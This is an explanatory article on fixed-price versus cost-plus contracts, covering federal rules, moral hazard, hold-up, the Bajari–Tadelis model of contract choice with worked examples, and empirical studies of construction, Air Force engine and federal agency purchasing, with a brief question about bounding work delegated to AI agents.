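# Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts for work of uncertain scope, and what they suggest about bounding work delegated to AI

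## Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts are the two basic ways of paying for work made to order. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum for a specified result, whatever the contractor spends. Under a cost-plus contract, also called a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Both forms are common in construction, weapons programmes, software and consulting, and a single contract can combine them.

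The choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts arises because custom work has no list price. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, contrast washing machines and computers, which have standard features and listed prices, with buildings, fighter jets and consulting services, which a seller has to fit to one buyer's needs. The buyer of a building must settle how to pay before anyone knows what it will cost. Procurement economics, the study of how organisations buy such things, explains the choice largely by how fully the buyer can describe the work in a specification (the written description later used to judge delivery) and how much it costs to change course once the contractor has started. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, combined these two factors in a formal model and concluded that cost-plus suits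 more complex projects, meaning roughly those that take more writing to describe in full.

### Who carries the cost risk

Cost risk is the chance that the work will cost more or less than the parties expected when they signed. US federal agencies buy under a rulebook called the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Part 16 of its current edition, the *FAR Overhaul*, defines with unusual precision who carries that risk under each form of payment.

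In a firm-fixed-price contract, the strictest fixed-price type, the price does not change with the contractor's actual costs. The contractor therefore bears all the cost risk. Economists call it the residual claimant because it keeps whatever is left of the price after paying its costs and absorbs any overrun.

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer carries the risk, within limits. According to a 2026 explainer in the National Law Review, costs on federal work must be "allowable, allocable, and reasonable". The buyer therefore needs people who can check the contractor's books. Federal cost-plus contracts also include an estimate of total cost that works as a ceiling, and a contractor that spends past it without approval does so at its own risk. The ceiling doesn't guarantee a finished result, so if the money runs out before a building has its roof, the buyer must either raise the ceiling or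 accept the building unfinished.

In a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the parties agree on a set fee at the start, and it stays the same whatever the work costs. Federal law forbids setting the fee as a percentage of cost, because the contractor would then earn more by spending more. At 8 percent, a contractor would earn $8 on a job that costs $100 and $11.20 if the cost rose to $140.

A time-and-materials contract pays an hourly rate that includes wages, overhead and profit, plus the actual cost of materials. The contractor carries the risk that an hour of labour costs more than the rate, and the buyer carries the risk that the job takes more hours than expected. The federal rules allow this form only when nobody can estimate the extent or duration of the work with reasonable confidence. Because the contractor gains nothing by working faster, agencies must monitor how the contractor works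 and set a ceiling price.

A unit-price contract pays a set amount per measured quantity, such as a cubic metre of excavated rock or a metre of laid pipe. The contractor bears the risk on the cost of each unit, and the buyer on how many units the job needs. Unit prices often appear in contracts labelled fixed-price. Chakravarty and MacLeod (2006), in *Construction Contracts*, a study of the standard forms American builders use, found that owners and contractors often agree unit prices for the parts of a job they cannot measure in advance.

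Other contracts also mix features of the two forms. A cost-plus contract with a guaranteed maximum price reimburses costs up to a cap, and a property lawyer told Chakravarty and MacLeod that such jobs normally reach the cap. If he was right, the owner in effect pays a fixed price and gets to see the accounts. Federal agencies sometimes pay a fixed sum for a set amount of research effort. The work usually ends in a report, but payment depends on the effort, not the findings. Under incentive contracts, the buyer and contractor share savings and overruns by a formula.

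### A worked example

Suppose an owner wants a house extension, which the owner and the contractor both expect to cost $100,000 to build. The actual cost will be $90,000 if all goes well and $140,000 if it does not. The owner can offer a fixed price of $110,000, or cost plus a fee of $8,000.

| Actual cost | Fixed price: owner pays | Fixed price: contractor earns | Cost-plus: owner pays | Cost-plus: contractor earns |
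|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 20 | 98 | 8 |
| 140 | 110 | −30 | 148 | 8 |

The two outcomes differ by 50. Under the fixed price, the contractor bears that whole difference, either gaining 20 or losing 30. Under cost-plus, the owner bears it, paying either 98 or 148.

These figures fit a job that costs 90 four times in five and 140 once in five, for an expected cost of 100. The owner pays 108 on average under cost-plus and 110 every time under a fixed price. The extra 2 is the price of certainty, which can be much higher on large projects. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, a study of major public works, reports that contracts demanding high certainty of on-budget and on-time delivery carry a disproportionate premium even when nobody renegotiates them. It attributes the premium to bidders and their suppliers each adding an allowance for what might go wrong.

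The example also assumes that the contractor finishes the job at a loss of 30, when it might prefer to walk away. Most owners therefore ask for a performance bond, which makes a bonding company liable, typically up to the amount of the bid, if the contractor fails to build what the plans and specifications describe.

### Moral hazard

The table uses the same two costs under both contracts, but in practice the type of contract affects the cost through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of one's choices. A builder on cost-plus who could save 5 by spending a few days finding cheaper roof timber has little reason to do so, because the saving goes to the owner. If such waste adds 5 to the cost of the extension, the average cost-plus bill rises from 108 to 113 and the fixed price of 110 becomes the better deal. In *Fixed-Price Development Contracts*, a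 study of American military aircraft purchases, Gansler, Lucyshyn and Lu (2012) argue that the general problem arises when the contractor and the buyer want different things and the buyer cannot easily observe what the contractor does. An owner who could watch every purchase would refuse to pay for the expensive timber.

Fixed prices remove this kind of carelessness but encourage carelessness about quality, because the contractor keeps whatever it saves by cutting quality where the specification leaves room. If the specification calls for a waterproof membrane under the floor and gives no thickness, the cheapest waterproof membrane meets it. Gansler and colleagues describe the same danger in weapons programmes, where a contractor may satisfy the letter of a requirement but miss what the military intended. The performance bond is little help here, since the bonding company guarantees only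 what the plans and specifications contain.

### What a building contract contains, and why plans fail

A fixed price protects the buyer only as far as the description of the work reaches, and a construction contract has a good deal of description in it. Typically the owner first hires an architect to design the building and then a contractor to put it up. Bajari and colleagues list six parts in the usual private-sector contract:

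- bidding documents
- general conditions
- supplementary conditions
- specifications
- drawings
- reports on the physical site

The drawings and specifications give enough engineering detail for a contractor to estimate its costs and bid. The site reports describe the soil and rock under the plot, often based on test borings. The general conditions cover the roles of owner, architect, contractor and subcontractors, the terms of payment, liability for finishing late, the grounds for ending the contract and the procedure for amending it. Much of this last part hardly varies between jobs.

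On paper, an owner can change the payment terms without changing the drawings. The American Institute of Architects' *Summary* of its standard general conditions shows that the same document is used with three different agreements between owner and contractor: a stipulated sum, cost plus a fee with a guaranteed maximum, and cost plus a fee without a maximum. But whether a contractor will quote a sensible fixed price depends on how good the drawings are.

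Even good drawings can fail on site, because every plot is different and nobody can test the plans before digging starts. Bajari and colleagues give four common causes. The design may not work as the architect expected if, say, a duct and a beam need the same space. The ground may differ from the site report. An architect and contractor working far from home may not know a local regulation. Bad weather may delay the work. Chakravarty and MacLeod add that the owner may want something different once the walls are standing. In their model, spending more on design makes a change of mind less likely but cannot rule it out.

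An incomplete contract lacks terms for some of the circumstances that may arise. Suppose the drawings for the house extension show a foundation trench, and the digger hits an old brick cistern that appears in no survey. The contract has a price for the trench but none for removing the cistern. The parties could have written clauses about cisterns, buried fuel tanks and unmarked graves, but each clause takes time and legal fees, and most would never apply. Gansler and colleagues make the same point about defence contracts, where defining every obligation in every scenario is often too expensive to be practical, even when it is possible. Chakravarty and MacLeod use the term more broadly, also counting a contract as incomplete when its terms for an event turn out to be inefficient or impractical.

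Their example, a house-painting job, shows what renegotiation, the bargaining over new terms after signing, can do to a buyer. An owner hires a painter for $5,000 to paint her house bright pink, which is worth $8,000 to her. The painter's costs are $1,000 for paint and $3,000 for labour, which leaves a profit of $1,000. After the painter has bought the pink paint, the owner learns that local rules permit only light grey, with a fine of $10,000 for any other colour. Grey is worth $7,000 to her, and switching costs the painter another $1,000 in paint. If a court enforced the contract exactly as written, the owner would pay $5,000 for a pink house plus the fine, and be $7,000 worse off overall. She would therefore be better off paying any total price for grey below $14,000, and the painter would be better off with anything above $6,000. Because it is too late for the owner to start again with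 someone else, the painter can ask for thousands of dollars more than the extra cost, a problem economists call hold-up.

American law and the standard contract forms prevent much of this. Under both, as Chakravarty and MacLeod explain, the owner may order the change, the painter must carry it out, and the owner must cover the extra cost. She pays $6,000 for a grey house, and the painter still makes $1,000. The two sides can still argue over how much a change costs, and on a building site that argument can be bitter, with the owner suspecting poor workmanship and the contractor blaming poor planning. Under a fixed price, they must agree on a new sum and sign an amendment called a change order, while under cost-plus the contractor does the extra work and adds it to the bill.

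Bajari and colleagues cite a 1986 survey by Ibbs and others of buyers and contractors on 36 building projects. Respondents said that fixed-price contracts needed more documentation, allowed less flexibility for change and produced a more adversarial relationship, while cost-plus contracts took more of the buyer's administrative effort but gave stronger incentives for quality. The sample is small and the answers are impressions, but they fit the reasoning above that a buyer who expects changes to be painful will put more work into the plans before signing.

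The federal rules follow the same logic. A firm fixed price is suitable where the agency has clearly defined specifications and can establish a fair price at the outset. An agency may use cost-reimbursement only where it cannot define its requirements well enough for a fixed price or cannot estimate the cost accurately enough. The cost can be uncertain even when the requirements are clear. For example, a farmer may know exactly what well she wants but not how much rock lies above the water.

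AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, can do some of the work that people now buy from contractors. People who give work to an agent may want to bound it by setting a limit that ends the work. The limit might apply to the result, the resources the agent uses, or the agent's goal. If buyers fix the price when they can say what they want, does their choice of contract show which kinds of work people can specify in advance and so could give to an AI agent as a bounded task?

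## The Bajari–Tadelis model of contract choice

According to Bajari and colleagues, older procurement theory usually took the project as known and the builder's costs as uncertain. They cite a 1993 book by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole as the main example. In that theory, the buyer tries to get a good price from a builder who knows its own costs better than she does. Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis instead assumed that buyer and builder are equally ignorant when they sign, and that problems arise later, when something comes up that the drawings do not cover.

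*Incentives and award procedures* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2006), a later handbook chapter, divides the buyer's task into three decisions: what to buy and how to describe it, which obligations and payments to put in the contract, and how to choose the supplier. The 2001 model covers the description and the payment, and its main idea is that the buyer should choose them together. Bajari and colleagues restated the model compactly and added the choice of supplier.

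### The buyer's payoff

A buyer wants a building that will be worth v to her if it meets her needs. Before work starts, she decides how much of the design to pay for and how to pay the contractor. She makes both choices so as to get the largest possible value of

**τv + (1 − τ)v(y) − c(y) − d(τ, T)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- τ (the Greek letter tau) is design completeness, a number between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the specification already covers whatever turns up during the work.
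- T is the complexity of the project, a number from zero upwards. Bajari and colleagues suggest reading it as the number of instructions a full specification would need.
- y is the form of payment, with y = 0 for a fixed price and y = 1 for cost-plus.
- v(y) is what the buyer gets from the building if the design turns out to have a gap, after she has borne the trouble of changing course.
- c(y) is the cost of production.
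- d(τ, T) is the cost of the design: drawings, site surveys, engineers' time.

The first two terms together are the building's expected value to the buyer. She gets v if the plans prove adequate, with probability τ, and only v(y) if they don't, with probability 1 − τ.

Bajari and colleagues introduce τ as the fraction of the necessary instructions that the buyer has written down, then interpret it as the probability that those instructions cover what happens. The two are equal only if every instruction is equally likely to matter. A sensible buyer writes the instructions most likely to matter first, so the first tenth should cover what happens more than a tenth of the time. The probability is the better reading because it is what affects her payoff.

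The formula contains no price, even for a fixed-price contract, because contractors compete for the job before signing. Contractors who expect to lose money on changes raise their bids to cover the loss, and those who expect to profit from changes bid lower to win the job. On average, the buyer therefore pays the project's full cost, including the cost of disputes.

### What a more complete design costs

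Bajari and Tadelis derive three properties of the design cost d:

- For a project of given complexity, a more complete design costs more.
- Reaching a given level of completeness costs more on a more complex project.
- Each further point of completeness also costs more on a more complex project. In calculus, ∂²d/∂τ∂T > 0.

The model's results depend mostly on the last property. Raising the coverage of a garden shed's plans from 80 to 90 percent might take one more sheet of drawings. For a hospital, the same increase might take several hundred, because there are many more places where a pipe can meet a beam.

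### Why a fixed price makes production cheaper

The production cost is lower under a fixed price, c(0), than under cost-plus, c(1), because of moral hazard, as with the roof timber. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, a survey of the theory that explains contracts and firms by the costs of making and changing deals, Tadelis and Williamson (2012) treat the contractor as weighing the effort of saving money against the share of the saving it will keep. Under a fixed price, the contractor therefore keeps looking for savings until the next one is not worth the effort.

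### Why a fixed price loses more when the plans fail

If the work needs no changes, the buyer gets v under both payment forms. The model's other key assumption is that v(0) is smaller than v(1), so the buyer loses more under a fixed price when changes are necessary. In the 2001 model this follows from private information. Neither side knows at signing what a change will cost, but once a change is needed, the contractor learns its cost and the buyer does not.

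Suppose the contractor building the house extension finds the old cistern, and the foundation needs extra support to keep the walls from cracking. The support is worth 20 to the owner. It will cost the contractor either 5 or 15, with equal probability, and only the contractor can tell which. Under a fixed-price contract, the owner has to offer a sum for the extra work. If she offers 15, the contractor always accepts and she gains 5. If she offers 5, the contractor accepts only when the cost is 5, so she gains 15 half the time, or 7.5 on average. She does better by offering 5, so half the time the support isn't built, even though it would cost 15 and is worth 20.

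Under cost-plus, the contractor bills the buyer for the cost of the support, whether 5 or 15, and gains nothing by arguing, so it always builds the support. The two sides' average combined gain is 10, compared with 7.5 under the fixed price.

Even an owner with the legal right to order the change has to establish its cost with someone who knows it better than she does. Tadelis and Williamson add that arguing over the cost is itself expensive. In their example, two parties dispute a sum of 10. A court would split it equally if neither had a lawyer, but a party that hires one when the other has none gets three quarters. If a lawyer costs less than 2.5, each side does better by hiring one whatever the other does. With lawyers at 2 each, both sides hire one and together spend 4, and the split is still equal.

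### How complexity favours cost-plus

For any given design, the fixed price is the better choice if

**c(1) − c(0) > (1 − τ) × [v(1) − v(0)]**

The left side is the production saving from a fixed price, which the buyer gets whether or not a change occurs. The right side is the probability of a change multiplied by the extra loss a change causes under a fixed price. A more complete design makes a change less likely and so favours the fixed price.

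The choice of payment also affects the design. More coverage lowers the buyer's risk of falling from v to v(y). That fall is larger under a fixed price, so a buyer who has chosen a fixed price should spend more on drawings. The two choices reinforce each other, so the model pairs a fixed price with a detailed design and cost-plus with a sketchy one.

When a project becomes slightly more complex, the buyer's payoff falls by roughly the extra cost of the design she had planned. Trimming the design recovers almost nothing, because she had already chosen the level of detail at which small changes barely affect her payoff. Added complexity raises the cost of a detailed design more than that of a sketchy one, so the fixed-price package, which has the more detailed design, loses value faster than the cost-plus package. Once cost-plus is better, it therefore stays better as complexity rises further.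 But if the production saving is larger than the whole extra loss from a change, the fixed price is always better, even with no design at all.

Complexity, T, does not appear in the inequality, so it affects the choice of payment only through the cost of writing down the design. Suppose a buyer already owns a full set of tested drawings for an intricate hospital because she built the same one in the next town. Under the model, a fixed price is the better choice for the second hospital, despite its complexity.

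### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. The building is worth v = 100 if the design holds. If the design fails, the building is worth 80 under a fixed price and 98 under cost-plus. Production costs 70 under a fixed price and 82 under cost-plus. The design cost is Tτ²/2, which has all three properties above and also makes each further point of coverage cost more than the last.

Under a fixed price, the buyer's payoff is 100τ + 80(1 − τ) − 70 − d, or 10 + 20τ − d. Under cost-plus, it is 100τ + 98(1 − τ) − 82 − d, or 16 + 2τ − d. With no design, the buyer gets 6 more under cost-plus, but a given increase in completeness adds ten times as much to the payoff under a fixed price.

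The buyer raises τ until the marginal cost of coverage, Tτ, equals its marginal benefit. That benefit is 20 under a fixed price and 2 under cost-plus, so the best τ is 20/T or 2/T, respectively.

| Complexity T | Fixed price: completeness | Fixed price: design cost | Fixed price: payoff | Cost-plus: completeness | Cost-plus: design cost | Cost-plus: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 8.00 | 18.00 | 8% | 0.08 | 16.08 |
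| 33 | 61% | 6.06 | 16.06 | 6% | 0.06 | 16.06 |
| 50 | 40% | 4.00 | 14.00 | 4% | 0.04 | 16.04 |

At T = 25, the buyer should pay for a fairly full design and fix the price. At T = 50, she should pay for little more than a sketch and use a cost-plus contract. The two packages are equally good at T = 33, where she switches and the best design drops from about 61 percent complete to about 6 percent.

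Mixing the packages is expensive. At T = 25, a buyer who fixes the price on the sketchy design gets about 11.5 instead of 18. A buyer who pays for the detailed design and then reimburses costs gets 9.6, because she spends 8 on drawings to avoid a loss of only 2.

The variable d covers only the design the buyer pays for before signing, so a value of 6 percent doesn't mean the hospital is built from a 6 percent design. On a cost-plus job, the architect can keep drawing during construction, and the small loss from 100 to 98 represents the cost of working that way.

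The example's losses from changes do not look exaggerated. At T = 33, the buyer under a fixed price loses 20 in about 39 percent of cases, or 7.9 on average, which is about 11 percent of the production cost. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that adaptation costs account for 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid on highway paving contracts, and paving is fairly routine work.

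### Bidders and fees

Bajari and colleagues extended the model to the choice between an auction and direct negotiation by assuming that production cost under a fixed price falls as more contractors bid. They paired auctions with fixed prices and negotiation with cost-plus, and argued that buyers can't sensibly auction a cost-plus job because bidders could compete only on the fee, which is a small part of the bill. Suppose one contractor can build for 80 and could earn 8 elsewhere, while a less efficient one needs 95 and could earn only 4 elsewhere. The less efficient contractor wins with a fee of 4, and the buyer pays 99 instead of 88.

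More bidders therefore favour the fixed price at any given level of complexity. In the worked example, the fixed price saves 12 in production, and the buyer switches to cost-plus at T = 33. If a building slump brings out more bidders and raises the saving to 15, she switches at 66. If a boom leaves few bidders and cuts the saving to 9, she switches at 22. The direction of the complexity result holds up, but the switching point moves a lot when costs change by only a few percent. Bajari and colleagues also had to assume that even a single fixed-price bidder is cheaper than a well-chosen contractor on cost-plus, which they call an extreme assumption.

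### Why only two forms of payment

A buyer could also share the costs with the contractor in any proportion. The compact version of the model excludes this by allowing y to be only 0 or 1. In *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (2000), an early version of the work, Bajari and Tadelis said they showed when the two simple forms beat other incentive contracts. In the abstract of the published paper, they write more cautiously that they "briefly discuss" how the simple forms might be preferable.

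The link between payment and design is one argument for choosing a pure fixed-price or cost-plus contract over a mixture. Suppose that at T = 33 the contractor bears half the costs and everything else falls halfway between the two forms, so production costs 76 and a failed design leaves a building worth 89. The best design is then one third complete, and the buyer gets 14.8, less than the 16.06 she gets from either pure form. Her design is too incomplete to make changes rare, yet it costs more than the design a cost-plus job needs. Under the same halfway assumption, splitting the costs is not the best choice at any level of complexity in the example, because giving the contractor a larger share of the costs makes a better design worth buying, and a better design makes a larger share worthwhile.

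The assumption that everything falls halfway is doubtful, because contractors make the easy savings first. In Tadelis and Williamson's numerical example, a contractor that bears half the costs delivers three quarters of the saving, net of its own effort, that it would deliver if it bore them all. With that fraction, production in the case above costs 73 instead of 76, the buyer's payoff from sharing rises to 17.8, and sharing beats both pure forms.

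Mixed contracts are harder to administer, which may be the more practical reason to avoid them. The buyer has to audit costs, as under cost-plus, and renegotiate the target cost whenever the work changes, as under a fixed price. Still, the case for using only pure fixed-price or cost-plus contracts is much weaker than the case that complexity affects the choice between them.

### Making it in-house

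A buyer who expects many changes might prefer to do the work in-house. In the 2000 version, Bajari and Tadelis applied the model to this choice and concluded that in-house production is better than buying for more complex products. Tadelis and Williamson later developed the idea in a separate model.

Bajari and Tadelis compare a market purchase, where the supplier runs its own production, with a single organisation in which a coordinator directs both the buyer's and the supplier's side. A supplier that controls its own work is better at cutting costs, but changes cost less under a coordinator, who can order them without bargaining. They also classify ways of organising work by the strength of the incentive to save and of administrative control. A market purchase has strong incentives and weak control, and production within an organisation has the reverse. A cost-plus contract is weak on both.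 The contractor does roughly what the buyer asks because it will be reimbursed, but the buyer cannot direct it as she could her own staff.

In this model, the choice of contract depends on both the complexity of the work and how hard the supplier is to replace. If any competent firm could take over when the plans change, the buyer can invite offers for the extra work. Changes are therefore costly only if the contract has a gap and the supplier is hard to replace, perhaps because it has special tooling or knows the job from the inside.

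In one numerical example, the buyer should make the product in-house if there is more than a 50 percent chance that the contract will need changes and the supplier will also be irreplaceable. If the contract has an 80 percent chance of needing changes and the supplier has a 50 percent chance of being irreplaceable, the combined probability is 40 percent, and she should buy. If the supplier's chance of being irreplaceable is 75 percent, the combined probability is 60 percent, and she should make the product herself. Tadelis and Williamson illustrate the danger of outsourcing with Boeing, which relied on outside suppliers for its 787 airliner on a scale it had never tried, ran into serious coordination problems in late 2007 and bought the fuselage supplier in 2009.

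Tadelis and Williamson argue that an owner cannot credibly promise to let a supplier run routine production and step in only when something changes. Such an arrangement would combine the advantages of separate firms and a single organisation. But the owner keeps the accounts, for instance, and can load costs onto the supplier's books until the promised reward for saving money disappears. Their result depends on this argument and on the assumption that weaker incentives ease changes more inside an organisation than between firms. They admit that this assumption has no deeper model behind it.

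### How far the assumptions hold

Measuring complexity by a single number, T, hides the difference between how many instructions a project needs and how likely it is to bring surprises. A data centre needs thousands of instructions, but most repeat those for the last data centre. Repairing a small medieval chapel needs far fewer, but is far more likely to surprise the builder because nobody knows what lies behind the plaster. A buyer who took T as a count of instructions would choose cost-plus for the data centre, when it suits the chapel better. T has to mean something closer to the cost of anticipating problems, which nobody can work out from a floor plan.

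For the chapel, more drafting may not help, however much the buyer spends. Tadelis and Williamson distinguish contracts that are incomplete because writing more would cost too much from contracts that nobody could complete, and the 2001 model describes the first kind. It can still represent the chapel if the design cost becomes prohibitive beyond a certain point. In the worked example, a fixed price is the better choice only if the plans cover at least a third of what may turn up, so a buyer who cannot get beyond 30 percent should choose cost-plus even for a tiny job.

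The model also assumes that a cost-plus contractor is careless but bills only for what it spent. In practice, audits and the false charges they miss both add to the buyer's bill. If they add 3 to the 82 in the worked example, the switching point moves from T = 33 to T = 66. If they add 6, the fixed price is better at every level of complexity. A buyer who can't check invoices should therefore hesitate over cost-plus even when the work is hard to specify.

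A more serious difficulty is that the buyer has to know how incomplete her own design is. Suppose that at T = 25 she spends 8 on drawings, believes that they cover 80 percent of what may happen, and fixes the price. She expects 18, but gets only 12 if the drawings cover 50 percent. Cost-plus would have been better for her if the true figure were below about 70 percent. The same error hardly matters under cost-plus, where ten points of completeness are worth only 0.2. A buyer who is unsure of her design's completeness thus has a reason to choose cost-plus that the model leaves out.

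Contractors may also know more than the buyer about the gaps. Bajari and colleagues report a widespread belief that bidders look for places where the plans will fail. If one bidder spots a flaw that will bring $1 million of profit through later changes, and its rivals miss it, that bidder can afford to bid lowest and will probably win. The buyer then gets an attractive price because her drawings are bad. Talking with a contractor before signing can reveal such flaws, but a contractor who will work for a fixed price has little reason to mention them.

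Finally, the buyer and contractor in the model deal with each other only once. A contractor that hopes for more work might ask a fair price for changes, which favours a fixed price, and might also look for savings it does not get to keep, which favours cost-plus. In the worked example, if trust raises the value of a building with a failed design from 80 to 86 under a fixed price, the fixed price is better at every level of complexity. If trust lowers the production cost from 82 to 79 under cost-plus, the buyer switches to cost-plus earlier, at T = 22.

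## Evidence that complexity drives the choice

The Bajari–Tadelis model predicts that buyers switch from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts as work becomes more complex. Economists have tested this prediction on buildings in Northern California, jet engines for the Air Force and purchases by US civilian agencies. Only the test on civilian agencies compares fixed-price contracts directly with the alternatives.

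### Private building in Northern California

Bajari and colleagues bought records of non-residential building projects from Construction Market Data Group, a company that tells contractors about upcoming jobs. The records cover about 25,600 projects from 1995 to 2000, of which 4,087 were private. The private jobs ranged from about $10,000 to nearly $800 million.

Private owners negotiated 43 percent of these jobs with a contractor they had picked, invited a shortlist of contractors to bid on 37 percent, and opened 18 percent to bids from any contractor who could get a bond. Public owners used open bidding for 97 percent of their projects, mostly because statutes required it. The difference is therefore not evidence that public buildings are simpler.

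The evidence on complexity comes from comparing private jobs with one another. Nobody had counted the instructions each building needed, so Bajari and colleagues used three stand-ins: the architect's or engineer's cost estimate, the floor area, and the number of kinds of work involved, such as wiring, plumbing and drywall. They reasoned that larger buildings with more trades take more hours to document.

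Owners negotiated more often on jobs that scored higher on any of the three measures. In estimates from 3,030 projects, doubling both the value and the floor area raises the odds of negotiation by about a quarter, which would turn a 43 percent chance into about 49 percent. In a smaller sample of 682 projects with data on the kinds of work involved, each additional kind raised the odds by about a tenth. The estimates control for whether the owner had built before.

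The timing of the jobs fits the model's other prediction, that owners are less likely to use auctions when few contractors are free to bid. Owners negotiated about 40 percent of jobs in 1995–96. That share rose to 48 percent in 1999, at the height of the local technology boom, when the average job drew about one fewer bidder, and fell back to 40 percent in 2000–01.

All three stand-ins measure size, so they would miss the difficulty of a job like the small medieval chapel. Size might also matter for a different reason, if few contractors can afford to take on a very large job. Bajari and colleagues checked this and found that larger jobs attracted slightly more bidders. But their private-sector check covered only 306 projects, presumably all put out to bid, so it cannot show how many bidders the negotiated jobs would have drawn.

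A more basic limit is that the records show how each owner chose a contractor but not how the owner paid. Bajari and colleagues inferred the payment terms from industry sources, which report that most negotiated contracts are cost-plus and nearly all auctioned ones are fixed-price. The records also don't cover how the jobs turned out, so they can't be used to check whether the negotiated projects needed more changes.

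The results also fit another explanation. An owner who negotiates can talk to the builder before the drawings are final and learn, for instance, that a cheaper wall system would do the same job. That advice is worth more on a complex building, so owners would negotiate complex jobs more often even if changes under a fixed price cost nothing extra. Bajari and colleagues accept that their results cannot separate the two explanations, and their conversations in the industry suggested that both motives matter.

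### Air Force engines

Reynolds (1989), in *Relational Contract*, a doctoral thesis by an Air Force officer, used a measure closer to the contracts themselves. He studied the purchase of one type of aircraft engine from two manufacturers and asked how far each contract "nailed down" the price at the start. With help from the Air Force's engine contracting officers and the federal procurement rules, he ranked the pricing terms from loosest to tightest:

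| Pricing term | Settled at signing | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price incentive | Target cost, target profit, ceiling price, formula for sharing savings and overruns | Final cost, and therefore the final price |
| Not-to-exceed price with economic price adjustment | Ceiling price, clause adjusting for the cost of labour and materials | Firm price, by negotiation |
| Not-to-exceed price | Ceiling price | Firm price, by negotiation |
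| Fixed price with economic price adjustment | Price, formula adjusting for the cost of labour and materials | Movements in those costs |
| Firm fixed price | Price | Nothing |

Reynolds separated price adjustments that follow a formula from those that need new bargaining. If a contract ties the price to a wage index, the price may rise by 6 percent, but neither side can influence the increase after signing. Under a not-to-exceed price, the parties still have to bargain over the final price, up to the ceiling.

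He found that contracts set the price more loosely when the engines were due further in the future and when the technology was less certain, which he measured by engineering change proposals. They set it more tightly when the manufacturer had a worse record, which he measured by litigated disputes. The results held up under several statistical methods.

Reynolds illustrates the effect of time with a house ordered today to be built in five years. Wages, materials, building methods and the owner's taste may all change before work starts, so a firm price today would probably suit neither side. Technical uncertainty can shrink, as it did with the engines. Their first contract set only initial targets for cost and profit, and the parties renegotiated these after the manufacturer had developed and flight-tested the engine, when they knew more about what production would cost.

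The contractor's record affects the contract for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the work. Reynolds imagines two equally skilled builders who could build the same house, one who charges fairly for changes and one who exploits them. An owner can leave details open with the fair builder but should settle them in advance with the other.

Reynolds had only 44 observations from 13 contracts, all with the same buyer, and observations from one contract are unlikely to be independent. His ranking is also debatable because he treats a fixed-price incentive contract as looser than a not-to-exceed price, even though the incentive contract settles more at signing. Most importantly, none of the five pricing terms is cost-plus. His results support the idea that uncertainty leads buyers to leave more of the price open, but they do not show when a buyer abandons fixed prices altogether.

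In a 1993 article on Air Force engine contracts, Crocker and Reynolds argued that complete contracts become easier to write as the buyer gains information over time, according to the summary in Warren and Huff's *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (2012).

### Federal offices short of staff

A complex building differs from a simple one in many ways besides the effort of describing it, and any of these might affect the contract. Patrick Warren, an economist at Clemson University, instead looked for times when the purchases stayed much the same but the people writing the contracts had less time. *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* (Warren, 2014) covers 150,000 contracts from 85 federal offices over 11 years. Warren found that when retirements left the remaining staff with more work, offices used firm fixed prices and competition less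 often, renegotiated more often and paid more.

These staff are contracting officers, the civil servants who plan purchases, write the terms and manage the contracts. Federal spending on contracts grew from just over $200 billion in 2000 to more than $500 billion in 2010, while the number of contracting officers grew by only 34 percent.

Warren and Huff set out the theory and the size of the effects in the 2012 report. They adapted the Bajari–Tadelis model by multiplying the cost of writing a contract by the officer's workload, because time spent on one contract is taken from others. Workload then affects the choice in the same way as complexity. In the previous section's worked example, the buyer fixes the price when complexity is 25 and uses cost-plus when it is 50. If the officer's time becomes twice as valuable elsewhere, a project with a complexity of 25 costs as much to specify as one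 of 50 did before, so the officer should switch to cost-plus for the same project.

Warren and Huff tested this using officers' retirements, which depend heavily on the age and years of service at which federal employees qualify for a full pension. Comparing busy offices with quiet ones would be misleading, because an agency that takes on harder work may both hire more officers and use fewer fixed prices, making the extra staff look like the cause. Warren and Huff also compared each agency with itself in other years, allowing for the mix of products it bought and the experience of its staff. They checked whether officers retired more when their agency had more contracts to write, and found only a weak relationship in the opposite direction.

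The sample contains new definite-quantity contracts worth more than $25,000. The table shows the estimated effect of having 10 percent more officers.

| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of 10% more officers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | 85% | +1 point | No |
| Open to all qualified bidders | 43% | +4 points | Yes |
| Substantive change after signing, all contracts | 37% | −1 point | No |
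| Substantive change after signing, services only | 43% | −2.5 points | Weakly |
| Contract terminated | Under 1% | −0.4 points | Yes |
| Final cost to the government | $2.4 million | −3% | No |

The evidence is strongest for the effects on competition and termination. The estimated effect on fixed prices is in the predicted direction, but its margin of error runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 2.7. A comparison that ignores retirements gives a statistically significant rise of 0.7 points. The hiring problem should make that figure too small, if anything, because harder work brings in more officers and reduces the use of fixed prices. Together, the estimates make a small positive effect likely.

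Officers' experience appears to matter as well as their number. Firm fixed prices were 2 to 3 percentage points more common in offices where the share of officers with more than 20 years of service was 10 points higher and the share with less than 10 years was lower by the same amount. Warren and Huff suggest that experienced officers write more complete contracts. However, retirements do not isolate this effect, and agencies with many experienced officers may differ in other ways.

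The defence results only partly match the earlier ones. Warren and Huff applied the same theory to 4.6 million contracts from 32 Defense Department offices between 2005 and 2010. Busier offices again competed less and had more contracts terminated, and their new definite-quantity contracts cost more. But they used more firm fixed prices, not fewer. Having 10 percent more officers was associated with about 2 percentage points less use of firm fixed prices on new definite-quantity contracts. Warren and Huff had to rely on the less trustworthy comparison because defence offices are so large that retirements even out from year to year.

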